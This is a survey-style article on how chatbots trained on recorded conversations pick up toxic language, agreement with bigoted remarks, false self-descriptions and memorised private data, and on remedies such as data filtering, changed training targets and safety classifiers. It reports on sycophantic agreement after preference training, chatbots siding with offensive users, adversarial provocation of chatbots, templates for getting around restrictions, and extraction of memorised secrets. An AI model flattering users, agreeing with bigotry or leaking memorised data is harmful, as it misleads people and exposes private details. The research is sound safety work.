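# Controlling what dialogue models learn from conversation data: filtering, curation and learning from users

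## How a chatbot learns from recorded conversations

A chatbot, or dialogue model, is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. The earliest ones followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have mostly built them by training a neural network on a large body of recorded human conversation, from which it learns to produce similar replies. The recordings often come from internet forums, where people help and amuse each other but also insult each other, repeat prejudices and give away private details. Xu, Ju and colleagues observed in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) that a network trained to mimic such conversations also learns their toxic and biased language.

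### Rules, retrieval and imitation

Rule-based chatbots go back to ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA matched the user's sentence against simple patterns, then rephrased it or asked a question. *A Survey of Available Corpora For Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Serban, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) recounts that this was enough to imitate a psychotherapist convincingly. Such a program outputs only sentences its author supplied and text it copies from the user. In *SAFETYKIT* (2022), Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues tested Kuki, a largely rule-based chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize for humanlike conversation five times. The replies that all of their detection tools flagged as unsafe often repeated some or all of the user's message.

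A retrieval system stores replies that people once wrote. It scores each stored reply against the conversation so far and sends the one with the highest score. Developers can in principle read the whole store and delete what they dislike. But the store is fixed, and for many messages it holds nothing suitable, as Gao, Galley and Li point out in their survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018).

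Gao and colleagues use the term "fully data-driven" only for models that learn entirely from data, with no expert knowledge built in. In such a dialogue model, a network trained on conversations composes each reply word by word, so it can produce sentences that nobody ever wrote, and developers have no list of possible replies to inspect. Serban and colleagues noted early on that a model must learn to simulate the behaviour of the speakers in its corpus to generate conversation this way. Commercial chatbots have often combined this method with others. In a 2018 survey of the industry, Gao and colleagues found that many products still used hand-written answers for common requests such as "tell me a joke".

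### From a Reddit thread to a reply

DialoGPT, a chatbot model from Zhang, Sun and colleagues at Microsoft, is a good example because they described each step of building it in *DialoGPT* (2019). They trained it on conversations from Reddit, a discussion site where anyone can reply to any comment, so a thread branches like a tree. For example, somebody might post that their bread will not rise. One reader suggests a warmer kitchen, and the poster thanks them. Another reader insults the poster by replying that some people should stay out of kitchens.

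Zhang and colleagues turned each path from the opening post to a final reply into one training example. The bread thread gives two examples, one with the post, the advice and the thanks, and another with the post and the sneer. Within an example, the turns up to a given point are the context, and the next turn is the response the model learns to produce. The post in the bread thread is therefore the context for both the kind advice and the sneer.

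The Microsoft team first removed examples that contained web links, were longer than 200 words or didn't appear to be in English. They also removed responses that matched a large blocklist of offensive phrases, and excluded many Reddit communities. About 147 million dialogues from 2005 to 2017 remained, totaling 1.8 billion words. The sneer about kitchens would probably have passed these filters because it contains no rude word.

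Training then works through each example one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the context and the response so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the network slightly to make the token the Reddit user wrote more probable. This is called maximum-likelihood training because it pushes the model to give the recorded responses the highest possible probability, regardless of their content.

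Developers usually train a chatbot in two rounds. They pre-train it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen set. Zhang and colleagues started from GPT-2, an OpenAI model already trained on web pages, and trained it further on Reddit. Facebook's BlenderBot, which Roller, Dinan and colleagues presented in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), was instead pre-trained on 1.5 billion Reddit comments. The team had filtered these by nine rules about such things as length, language, links and known bots, but no rule checked for offensive wording. For fine-tuning, they used conversations that paid online workers ("crowdworkers") had held on request, under instructions to avoid toxic language. Some workers practised getting to know a stranger, while others practised showing empathy or discussing a topic from Wikipedia. Together, these sets held fewer than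 half a million utterances, roughly one for every three thousand Reddit comments.

A trained model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a decoding method uses those probabilities to produce a reply. The simplest method takes the most likely token at each step. Beam search keeps several partial replies and extends the most probable ones, while sampling draws the next token at random, often from a short list of likely candidates. Changing the decoding can have a large effect even when the network stays the same. Roller and colleagues found that when they forced beam search to produce at least 20 tokens, human judges preferred the result to the unconstrained version by 83% to 17%. Zhang and colleagues released their trained network but withheld the decoding code because the replies were occasionally toxic.

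### From film subtitles to assistants

The method is older than DialoGPT. In 2011, researchers treated a reply as a kind of translation of the message before it, and Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, applied the idea to neural networks. Their "sequence-to-sequence" model read a message one token at a time and then wrote its answer the same way. They trained one version on chats from a computer helpdesk and another on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. The results were often fluent, but Vinyals and Le conceded that they were "optimizing the wrong objective function", because people talk to exchange information and pursue longer-term goals, and predicting the next line captures neither.

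Training for today's assistants still begins with next-token prediction on a huge corpus. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the resulting base model is generally not yet fit for practical use, so developers train it further. The full sequence can be seen in the Olmo 3 models, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, published the data for every stage along with *Olmo 3* (2025). Pre-training covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Instruction training then used examples of requests with good answers. In preference training, the next stage, the model sees two answers to the same request and learns to favour the one marked as better. The last stage was reinforcement learning, largely on tasks where a program can check the answer.

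Recorded conversations are still an important part of the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 302,406 instruction examples drawn from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with a chatbot. These make up about one in seven of the instruction examples, and the share for preference training is about one in five. The added training stages can also teach bad habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement that flatters the user at the expense of accuracy, more than doubled after preference training and remained elevated afterwards. Nobody had selected the data for flattery. In 125,000 of the answer pairs, a large model had written the preferred answer and a much smaller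 one had written the rejected answer.

### What counts as unwanted content

Dinan and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a chatbot's replies go wrong, and give each a name.

In the "instigator effect", the system produces harmful content itself. The usual example is Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft shut down in 2016 over its offensive posts. What counts as harmful depends partly on the user. For example, one chatbot read out a news item declaring Santa Claus "definitely dead", which is harmless unless the user is a young child.

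The "yea-sayer effect" is a bad response to a user's harmful remark, typically agreement. The reply can look harmless until it is read with the remark it answers. To measure the effect, Dinan and colleagues sent five chatbots 510 messages that each paired a social group with a negative adjective. More than half of DialoGPT's replies opened with "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and went on to agree. Reddit users downvote comments they dislike, so the model had learned a stock expression of sympathy from its Reddit training data and used it in reply to bigoted messages.

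The "impostor effect" is a false impression of what the system is or can do, where that could lead to harm. Vinyals and Le published a mild example from their subtitle model. Its answers described it as female and born in 1977, and as a lawyer or a doctor depending on how they worded the question about its work. Film characters have birthdays and jobs, so a model that imitates their lines will produce such claims too. Bad advice can be more serious. One person in a 2018 study told Apple's Siri that they were taking the opioid OxyContin and asked how much they could drink that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the person concluded that drinking was fine until then. Siri was not a fully data-driven system, and Dinan and colleagues note that none of these failures is unique to neural networks. The same group's earlier paper, *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*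 (2021), used "impostor" only for unsafe advice. The 2022 definition also covers a chatbot that passes itself off as human.

A fourth kind of unwanted content is private information. The 2021 paper lists leaks of personal information as a further harm but leaves them out of its scope. They arise through the same mechanism, because a model that learns to reproduce conversations may reproduce a name or telephone number that somebody typed into one. Vinyals and Le removed common names, numbers and full web addresses from their helpdesk chats before training. Tools that look for offensive language will not find a leaked address in a polite sentence.

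### Where developers can intervene

Developers can intervene earliest by changing the training text. Filtering removes examples by a rule or with a safety classifier, a separate model that labels messages as acceptable or not. Xu and colleagues tested two versions. One dropped a response if the classifier flagged it or its context. The other dropped everything by any author who had more than 12% of their posts flagged. They stress that the pre-training data must be filtered too, because a model pre-trained on offensive language can still use it after fine-tuning on clean data. In curation, developers choose, commission or rewrite the text, as Facebook did with its crowdworkers.

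Removing abusive conversations from the training data also removes examples of decent responses to abuse. Developers can instead keep the offensive context and change how the model learns to respond to it. One method changes the training target by replacing the recorded response with a preferred one. Another uses a control token, which leaves the response unchanged but adds a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" to every example. Developers then fix the label to "safe" when people use the model.

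Other methods leave training as it is and act on the output. Developers can forbid listed words during decoding, although a model can still compose an insult from permitted words. They can also build a two-stage model, in which a safety classifier checks both the user's messages and the chatbot's, and the system sends a prepared reply if the classifier flags either as unsafe. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the prepared reply was either a noncommittal apology or an offer to switch to one of 1,087 harmless topics. Developers can easily replace the classifier with a better one, but anyone who downloads an open model can also remove it.

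Some developers continue to train a chatbot after its release on its conversations with the public. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a chatbot that Meta, Facebook's parent company, designed to be trained this way. Such a chatbot can learn from explicit feedback (ratings that users give on purpose) or implicit feedback (signals in what users write or do next). Users therefore write part of the training data, and some of them are trolls, who supply bad input or false ratings through malice or carelessness. Developers have to decide whose conversations to learn from and which ratings to believe.

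### Three ways to measure the result

Nearly every experiment on these methods uses one of three measures. One is a word list, which counts the replies that contain a banned word or phrase. It is easy to run and understand, but it misses most harmful replies. Dinan and colleagues tested one on 500 labelled messages from conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot. When the list flagged a message, it was right 94% of the time, but it caught only 7% of the unsafe messages. Provoked conversations contain a lot of hostility without swearing, so a word list may catch a larger share in ordinary chat. The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. In a test by Roller and colleagues on Reddit conversations, a word list flagged 12.9% of the human replies and 4.4% of those from a small model trained on Reddit, which suggests that the model used offensive language about a third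 as often as people did. A safety classifier found almost no difference, flagging 18.5% of the human replies and 17.8% of the model's.

The classifier caught more, finding 49% of the unsafe messages among Dinan and colleagues' 500, but only 70% of the messages it flagged were unsafe. Its main weakness is that its errors affect some groups of speakers more than others. Dinan and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets labelled tweets by self-identified African Americans as offensive up to twice as often as other people's. A filter built on such a classifier would remove those speakers' messages from the training data at a higher rate.

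Researchers use human judgement as the standard for checking the other two methods. In the adversarial test that Xu and colleagues devised, a crowdworker chats with the model for 14 turns while trying to provoke it into saying something unacceptable. The worker marks each reply as safe or unsafe and estimates what share of the population would object. Three other workers then check the labels. People often disagree about what is offensive, and researchers usually settle this by majority vote, which can override the views of the minority that a remark is about. The crowdworkers who vote also differ a good deal from the public that will use the chatbot.

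## Why imitation repeats unwanted content: the argument and the corpus counts

Maximum-likelihood training leads a model to repeat the offensive content in its training data, because the loss is lowest when the model produces such content exactly as often as people did. This follows from a few lines of algebra, and a 2017 experiment on Twitter conversations roughly confirmed it. But the result applies to each context separately, so a corpus's average rate of offensive content is a poor guide to how a model will answer a bigot, or whether it will reveal a password someone typed once.

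### The loss is lowest when the model matches its data

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, give the loss that developers minimise when they fine-tune a chat model. The model assigns a probability to each token of the recorded response, given the context and the response so far. The loss is minus the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Since the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, the loss for a whole response y is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model would write exactly y in that context. The loss is zero when p(y) is 1 and grows without limit as p(y) approaches zero.

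Now suppose that many people responded to the same context, and write q(y) for the share of them who wrote y. The average loss over their responses is

−Σ q(y) log p(y) = −Σ q(y) log q(y) + Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

where the sums run over all the responses that people gave. The term −Σ q(y) log q(y) is the entropy of the data. It measures how varied people's responses were, and training cannot change it. The remaining term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model. It can't be negative. Since log z is never more than z − 1, the divergence with its sign reversed is at most Σ p(y) − Σ q(y), and that difference is zero or less because the shares q(y) add up to 1 and the probabilities p(y) to no more than 1. The divergence is zero only when p(y) equals q(y) for every response. So the loss is lowest when the model gives each response exactly the probability with which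 people wrote it. If such a perfect imitator samples its replies, the chance of an offensive one equals the share of offensive responses in the data.

If 1,000 people replied to the post about bread that will not rise, and 40 of the replies were offensive, a perfect imitator would be offensive 4% of the time. Making it less offensive would increase its loss. If the loss measures only whether a reply is offensive, and uses natural logarithms, the imitator's average loss is 0.168. A model that was offensive 1% of the time would have a loss of 0.194, and one that gave the offensive replies no probability would have an infinite loss.

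If the decoding method instead always picks the single most likely reply, the same reply comes out every time, so the rate of offence for this context is either 0% or 100%. It is 0% if the most common reply is "try a warmer kitchen". But each exact wording has its own probability, so if the 960 decent replies are all worded differently while several of the 40 offenders typed the same stock insult, the rate is 100%.

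Real models only approximate this. Their size is limited, and most contexts appear only once in their training data, so the models have to estimate the distribution of likely responses from similar contexts.

### A test on Twitter conversations

Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, ran an automatic detector of offensive language and hate speech over four collections of dialogue. They also trained two neural dialogue models, HRED and VHRED, on the Twitter collection, and gave them Twitter contexts from a separate validation set. Each model answered once by sampling and once by beam search, with about 750,000 replies per setting. The detector then marked these shares of the text:

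| Text | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter conversations | 3.63% | 0.63% |
| HRED replies, sampling | 4.06% | 0.65% |
| VHRED replies, sampling | 3.60% | 0.47% |
| HRED replies, beam search | 0.21% | 0.01% |
| VHRED replies, beam search | 0.48% | 0.06% |
| Reddit discussions of politics | 4.50% | 2.38% |
| Film dialogue | 2.28% | 0.66% |
| Technical help with Ubuntu | 0.13% | 0.01% |

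When the models generated replies by sampling, their replies were offensive about as often as those of the people they had learned from. With this many replies, the gap between 3.63% and 4.06% is too large to be chance, but it is less than half a percentage point.

Beam search cut HRED's rate of offensive replies to about a nineteenth of its rate under sampling. The network was the same in both settings, but beam search favours the most likely replies, which in most contexts are presumably bland. Even so, HRED produced 1,607 offensive replies under beam search, and switching back to sampling would restore the full rate. (For VHRED, Henderson and colleagues report 0.48%, although their count of 3,010 replies comes to about 0.40%.)

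The source of the conversations matters just as much. Offensive language is about 35 times as common in the Reddit politics collection as in the Ubuntu chats, where people help each other with an operating system.

The reliability of these numbers depends on the detector, which Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues presented in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017). On their own test data, it had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.90 across all categories, but only 0.44 and 0.61 for hate speech. This means that more than half of the messages it labelled as hate speech were something else, and it missed about four in ten of the real ones. It also mistook about 2% of innocuous tweets for hate speech. Most tweets are harmless, so wrongly flagging even one in 160 of them could account for the whole Twitter figure of about 0.6%.

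In the Ubuntu chats, the detector misclassified "killing a process", which means stopping a program, as hate speech. Henderson and colleagues removed these cases, leaving the 0.01% in the table. Later detectors have also performed poorly on ordinary posts. *HateDay* (2024), a study of tweets representative of one day on Twitter, attributes part of this to tweets that are offensive but not hateful, which outnumber hateful ones and receive many of the highest scores. The hate-speech column is therefore weak evidence of how much hate speech each collection contains. Comparing a model with its source is safer because the same detector scored both, provided that it makes the same kinds of error on machine-written and human text.

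Counting offensive messages also misses prejudice that appears only as a pattern across many messages, none of which needs to be offensive. In another experiment, Henderson and colleagues had a language model generate 1,000 continuations from each of 100 occupations, half of them stereotypically male and half stereotypically female. Of the gendered words in the continuations, 75% were male for the "male" occupations and 72% were male even for the "female" ones. Starting the model from word representations that other researchers had adjusted to reduce gender bias changed the averages by only 1 to 2.5 percentage points.

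### Replies depend on what the user has just written

A model's overall rate of offensive replies is an average over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose a model replies offensively to 2% of ordinary comments and 30% of offensive ones. On a forum where 5% of comments are offensive, its overall rate is 3.4%. A user who is offensive in every message will get offensive replies from the same model 30% of the time.

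In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured this dependence in 2,000 Reddit threads. They had DialoGPT and OpenAI's general language model GPT-3 each add a reply to every thread. Five crowdworkers per thread judged which comments were offensive and whether each comment agreed with those before it. The human replies agreed with 41.62% of offensive comments but only 12.89% of safe ones. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one, a weaker tendency than in the human replies.

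Baheti and colleagues suspect that most Reddit users don't answer an offensive comment unless they agree with it. If so, the recorded responses come from a self-selected group, because people who disliked the comment and moved on left no text for a model to imitate.

The team chose many of the threads because they were likely to be offensive. Half came from communities known for such content, and half of all the threads were selected because a classifier had labelled the last comment offensive. The share of offensive comments in the collection therefore does not represent Reddit as a whole, although this affects the comparison between offensive and safe contexts less. The crowdworkers were also inconsistent in judging whether one comment agreed with another, scoring only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency. The team counted a comment as agreeing if two of the five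 workers thought so. As a check, the researchers ran their own classifiers over five million threads from six months of Reddit, and again found agreement about three times as common after offensive comments as after safe ones. Those classifiers were weak at recognising agreement, and the team used only their confident predictions, which left 27% of the replies to offensive comments unclassified, compared with 9% of the replies to safe ones.

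In the same data, Microsoft's blocklist had removed most of DialoGPT's swearing but not its insults. Crowdworkers judged 179 of DialoGPT's 2,000 replies offensive, against 389 for GPT-3. Only 3.35% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained a listed profanity, compared with 39.59% for GPT-3 and 66.47% for Reddit users. In another 250 threads, all ending in an offensive comment, human judges found 26% of DialoGPT's replies offensive.

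BlenderBot, which Facebook had fine-tuned on polite conversations, gave fewer offensive replies in that test (13.6%) but agreed with the offensive comment more often than DialoGPT (26.0% against 21.2%). It often began with a sympathetic "I know, right?". Being polite to the user can thus make a chatbot more likely to agree with them. Baheti and colleagues then tried to train DialoGPT not to agree with offensive comments, with partial success.

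Their best classifier for offensive language had an F1 score of 0.71 on all comments but only 0.49 on DialoGPT's replies, many of which made little sense. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A detector can thus make more errors on a model's text than on human text, which leaves some doubt about how closely HRED matched Twitter in the Twitter experiment.

Today's assistants have had much more training than DialoGPT, but the tone of their replies still varies with the user's. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. On every platform, the average toxicity of the user's turns in a conversation correlated with the average toxicity of the chatbot's, with coefficients between 0.45 and 0.66. Some of this is probably compliance, since both sides score high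 when a user asks for an obscene story and gets one, and the correlation cannot separate compliance from imitation.

### Rare items that a model learns by heart

A model may reproduce a secret word for word even if it occurs only once in a million lines and barely affects any average. Henderson and colleagues showed this on a small scale. They took 10,000 message-and-reply pairs from the Ubuntu chats and added ten pairs, each with a five-word key as the message and a five-word secret as the reply. They trained a simple sequence-to-sequence model on the mixture. After enough passes through the data, the model responded to the keys with their secrets with nearly 100% accuracy. Secrets made up of words already common in the chats were harder to extract.

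The planted pairs were about 0.1% of the data, but each key occurred with only one reply, the secret. The secret is therefore 100% of the recorded responses to that key, so a model that matches its data will always leak it when given the key. By the same calculation, such a model will reply offensively to the bread post 4% of the time.

Ten thousand pairs is a tiny corpus, and the model went through it many times. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested memorisation in a controlled experiment at the scale of pre-training. They inserted biographies, chats and other texts into corpora of 100 and 500 billion tokens, repeating some up to 256 times and leaving others out for comparison. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. For the same number of copies, the models memorised less from the larger corpus, so memorisation depends on how frequent a text is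 relative to the rest of the corpus. The larger model needed fewer copies to memorise a text than the smaller one.

How much an attacker can extract depends on what the attacker already knows. When the smaller corpus contained 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who knew most of the facts could almost always get a missing one from the 8-billion-parameter model. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse. The inserted chats leaked more indirectly. Given a description of a person and ten usernames, the model picked the right username up to 34% of the time when the chats had appeared 64 times, compared with 10% by guessing. When it was given the username and asked for the description, it did little better than chance.

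What a model memorises depends on more than repetition. In one experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned an OpenAI model on customers' messages to a bank, and added 64 invented customers whose four-digit codes the model had to include in its replies. In one version of the training data, the customer's message contained the code. The model learned to copy it, and even after 64 repetitions it showed almost no memory of the code when the researchers hid it from the message. In the other version, the code was blanked out of the message, so the model could reproduce it only from memory. After 16 repetitions, the model ranked the typical customer's code first among all 10,000 possibilities.

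This fits the loss function. If the model can copy the code from the context, copying makes the loss about as low as it can go, and memorising the code doesn't help. A chatbot that learns from forum threads often has nothing to copy. When somebody posts a telephone number that hasn't appeared earlier in the thread, the model can predict it only by memorising it.

Memorization also depends on when a text appears in training. Wei and colleagues found that a model forgot texts which appeared only in the first quarter of training and remembered more when the texts came in the last quarter. They therefore recommend putting sensitive data early. In the bank experiment, the model also remembered late codes best when the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, stayed constant. When the rate declined during training, as it often does, the order reversed and the model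 hardly retained the late codes. The model also remembered codes it had seen four times far better if the same training run contained other codes with more repetitions. A developer therefore cannot tell whether a model will reveal a telephone number just by counting how often the number occurs in the corpus.

### Audits of conversations with chatbots

Since 2023, researchers have published large logs of people talking to chatbots, and developers train new models on them. The new model usually learns to produce the chatbot's answers, with the person's messages as context. The rate of unwanted content in the chatbot's turns is therefore the one to compare with the trained model's behaviour. The rate in users' turns shows how often such content appears in the messages the model learns to answer.

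*WildChat* (Zhao et al., 2024) checked a million conversations with two classifiers. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of users' turns and 5.18% of the chatbot's, while Detoxify flagged 8.12% and 3.91%. Both tools flagged only 3.73% of users' turns, and when the researchers read examples that just one tool had caught, most were toxic. At least one tool flagged 10.46% of users' turns. The moderation tool categorized 88.51% of the flagged user turns as sexual, so the mix is quite different from the insults and slurs found on Twitter.

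With the same moderation tool, Yan and colleagues found lower rates in conversations that users had shared publicly, 2.9% for users and 3.2% for the chatbots. People choose what to share, whereas WildChat offered free and anonymous access to ChatGPT, which Zhao and colleagues think attracted users with something to hide. The chatbot's rate also depended on the model's version. In April and May 2023, the chatbot's turns in WildChat were toxic more often than the users' turns, but the chatbot's rate fell sharply after OpenAI updated the model in late June.

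A model trained on a full conversation log can learn mostly from a small number of heavy users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) reports that 10% of the 573,453 English conversations in WildChat were sexually explicit and 17% carried the collection's "toxic" label. Requests for fiction made up 34% of all the conversations and 71% of the toxic ones. Of the users who asked for fiction, 2% produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Counting only one conversation per user reduced fiction's share of the collection to 7.1%.

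Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, looked for users who abused the chatbot in 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. They combined the moderation labels with a list of hostile phrases, and at least one of the two flagged 4.96% of users' turns. After checking a sample of the flagged messages, they estimated that 0.90% of turns were actual mistreatment. When only the moderation tool had flagged a message for harassment or hate, the user was usually asking the chatbot to write something toxic, not attacking it. The tools also missed an uncertain amount of mistreatment. An author reread 29 unflagged messages and found 4 cases.

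The share of conversations with harassment ranged from 0.54% for one model to 7.21% for another. Much of that gap was already present in users' opening messages, so it reflects who used each model more than how the model behaved. Of the flagged turns, 37.4% exactly repeated an earlier one, often a template for getting around a chatbot's restrictions.

Curators do remove some of this material. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a later, larger release of WildChat. The curators removed 1.54 million toxic conversations, about a third of the full collection, which left 3.20 million.

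Private details are harder to remove. WildChat's makers had run a tool that deletes names, addresses and similar identifiers, but when Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) checked a sample with a different tool in *Trust No Bot*, it flagged personal details in more than 70% of the queries. That figure overstates the harm, because it includes fictional characters and bits of program code that the tool mistook for web addresses. However, the researchers also found working email addresses, access keys for online services and a real passport number. Almost 15% of the queries touched on sensitive matters that these tools are not built to detect, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

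In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Personal information appeared in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages. They removed every message that their filter had flagged for stating an age, gender, religion or similar detail, then asked a language model to guess the writers' traits from the rest. It scored 0.86 out of 1 for country and 0.76 for gender. Many of its guesses relied on stereotypes. It tended to take technical questions as a sign that the writer was a man, and it classified half of the women as men.

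## A direct comparison of data filtering, changed training targets and output checks

In 2020, Xu and colleagues at Facebook compared the main remedies for offensive replies on one family of chatbots. When people deliberately provoked the chatbot, a safety classifier that checked messages while the chatbot was running gave the best protection. Filtering the training data cut the rate of offensive replies to Reddit comments by up to nearly two-thirds, but the team did not test the filtered models against deliberate provocation. We therefore cannot tell from their experiments how filtering ranks against the other methods under provocation, where protection matters most.

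### The chatbot and its tests

The team started from the 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot. Pre-training a model of that size on Reddit again for every remedy would have cost too much, so they ran some of the comparisons, including all those of filtering, on models with 400 million parameters.

In the automatic tests, each model replied to 2,000 contexts from Reddit and 2,000 from ConvAI2, a collection of conversations in which crowdworkers get to know each other. A word list and a safety classifier from 2019 scored the replies. The classifier flagged 16.5% of the human-written replies from Reddit and 3.9% of those from ConvAI2.

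The adversarial test used 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke one of six chatbots. Each model under test read the conversation and wrote the next reply, and three people judged it. According to the instructions Xu and colleagues published with their data, the judges rate only this last reply. Fixed conversations make the comparison fair because every model faces the same provocations, but nobody can adjust their tactics to the model being tested, as a real troll would.

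A chatbot that answered every message with "I don't know how to respond" would pass any of these tests, so the team also measured how engaging each model was. Crowdworkers chatted normally with each model. Judges then saw one of these conversations beside one with the original BlenderBot and chose which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation.

Before the team added any remedy, BlenderBot's extra training on polite conversations had made it less offensive in ordinary conversation but had given it no measurable protection against people who set out to provoke it. It produced flagged replies to 10.0% of the Reddit contexts, compared with 19.3% for a model trained only on Reddit. In the adversarial test, judges accepted 55.0% of BlenderBot's replies and 57.2% of the Reddit model's. With 180 conversations, each figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, which is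 too large to tell the two models apart.

### Collecting provocations

The adversarial conversations come from a larger dataset called Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, which has 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive. The chatbots wrote a third of these and the crowdworkers wrote the rest.

Many workers began by swearing at the chatbot, which was of little use because existing classifiers already recognise profanity. The team then rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive topics. This roughly doubled the odds that a worker would mark a chatbot's reply as unsafe, but raised the odds that later raters would do so by only about a fifth. The odds of an unsafe reply also rose by about 15% with each further message in a conversation, which Xu and colleagues attribute to workers discovering the weak points of the chatbot they were talking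 to.

The chatbots replied offensively to about a third of the offensive messages and to 12.9% of the inoffensive ones. This fits the earlier finding that a model's replies depend heavily on what the user has just written. The raters, all English speakers in the United States, often disagreed about what was offensive. When choosing only between offensive and safe, their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

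The team used most of the data to train a new safety classifier, which reached an F1 score of 0.81 on held-out conversations of the same kind. The best classifier trained only on other sources, such as Wikipedia comments and single messages written to fool a classifier, reached 0.62. Without the preceding turns, the new classifier still scored 0.78, so most of the gain came from training on provocations.

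Other researchers have since reused the dataset. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes a more accurate classifier trained on it, which scored the replies of a chatbot built on the language model Gopher. The paper also reports that tools that ignore the conversation history have poor accuracy. *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (2023) uses the conversations as a benchmark for dialogue safety.

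### Removing messages or authors

Removing the individual Reddit examples that a safety classifier had flagged left 70% of the training data, while removing everything by authors with more than 12% of their posts flagged left 30%. The team trained three 400-million-parameter models from scratch, one on each reduced set and one on the full data.

The model trained on everything produced flagged replies to 15.9% of the Reddit contexts. Removing authors reduced this to 11.1%, and removing individual examples reduced it to 5.8%. The author filter discarded more than twice as much text but achieved less than half the reduction. Xu and colleagues suggest that many people who are usually polite write something offensive now and then. Such people stay below the 12% threshold, so their offensive comments remain in the training data.

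Neither filter made the model worse at predicting polite conversation, even though one of them removed most of the data. But the 5.8% is surprisingly high for a model trained without any responses the filter classified as offensive. One likely reason is that the test contexts were unfiltered, and these models often copy words from the message they are answering.

The advantage of removing individual examples disappeared after both models received the same polite fine-tuning as BlenderBot, with rates of 6.4% for the model with authors removed and 6.8% for the model with examples removed. The team reported no unfiltered small model with this fine-tuning, so how much of the benefit of filtering remained is unknown. In the large model, polite fine-tuning alone had nearly halved the rate.

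### Replacing the response with a change of subject

To change the training target, the team replaced the response in flagged examples with an invitation to talk about a randomly chosen harmless topic, such as paddleboarding. The classifier is used only to prepare the data, and nobody can remove it from the finished chatbot because its classifications have shaped the model.

Changing the training targets worked in some conversations. When a user said that women belong in the home, the original BlenderBot replied "They sure do", while the model with changed targets suggested talking about Piccadilly Circus.

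The team found it difficult to choose how many responses to replace. For the first small model, they replaced the response in half of the flagged Reddit examples and deleted the other half. Only 0.05% of the resulting model's replies were flagged as offensive, but it kept changing the subject unnecessarily. The team measured this by how much the words in its replies to ConvAI2 contexts overlapped with the words in people's replies. The overlap was 0.072, about half the unfiltered model's 0.153.

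Fine-tuning on polite conversations raised the overlap to 0.187, but the model lost the caution it had learned in pre-training. The classifier flagged 13.2% of its replies, about twice the rate of the two filtered models after the same fine-tuning. The team then also mixed changes of subject into the fine-tuning data. With enough of them, the rate fell to 0.2% and the overlap was almost unchanged at 0.186. Fine-tuning can evidently remove behaviour learned in pre-training unless developers train for it again during fine-tuning.

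For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the team varied the weight given to changes of subject during fine-tuning. The figures for Reddit contexts show how the method achieved its low rates:

| Weight on changes of subject | Flagged replies | Replies that changed the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 10.0% | – |
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 12.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 29.3% |
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 49.1% |
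| 1.5 | 0.9% | 66.1% |

The team chose the last version for the human tests. Under 1% of its replies were offensive, largely because it changed the subject in response to two-thirds of what Reddit users had written, although the filter had found something offensive in only 30% of the Reddit training examples. *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), the shorter conference version of the study, gives an even higher rate of changing the subject, 95.8%. On ConvAI2 contexts, the model in the table changed the subject only 0.2% of the time, so the word-overlap score, which the team computed only on ConvAI2, could not reveal the problem.

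A third large model was trained from the start of pre-training to change the subject. It did so for 97.2% of the Reddit contexts, yet judges accepted only 68.3% of its replies in the adversarial test. This may be because it had partly learned to recognise Reddit's style instead of offensive content. The adversarial conversations are one-to-one chats, which look more like ConvAI2 than a forum thread, and the model rarely changed the subject on ConvAI2.

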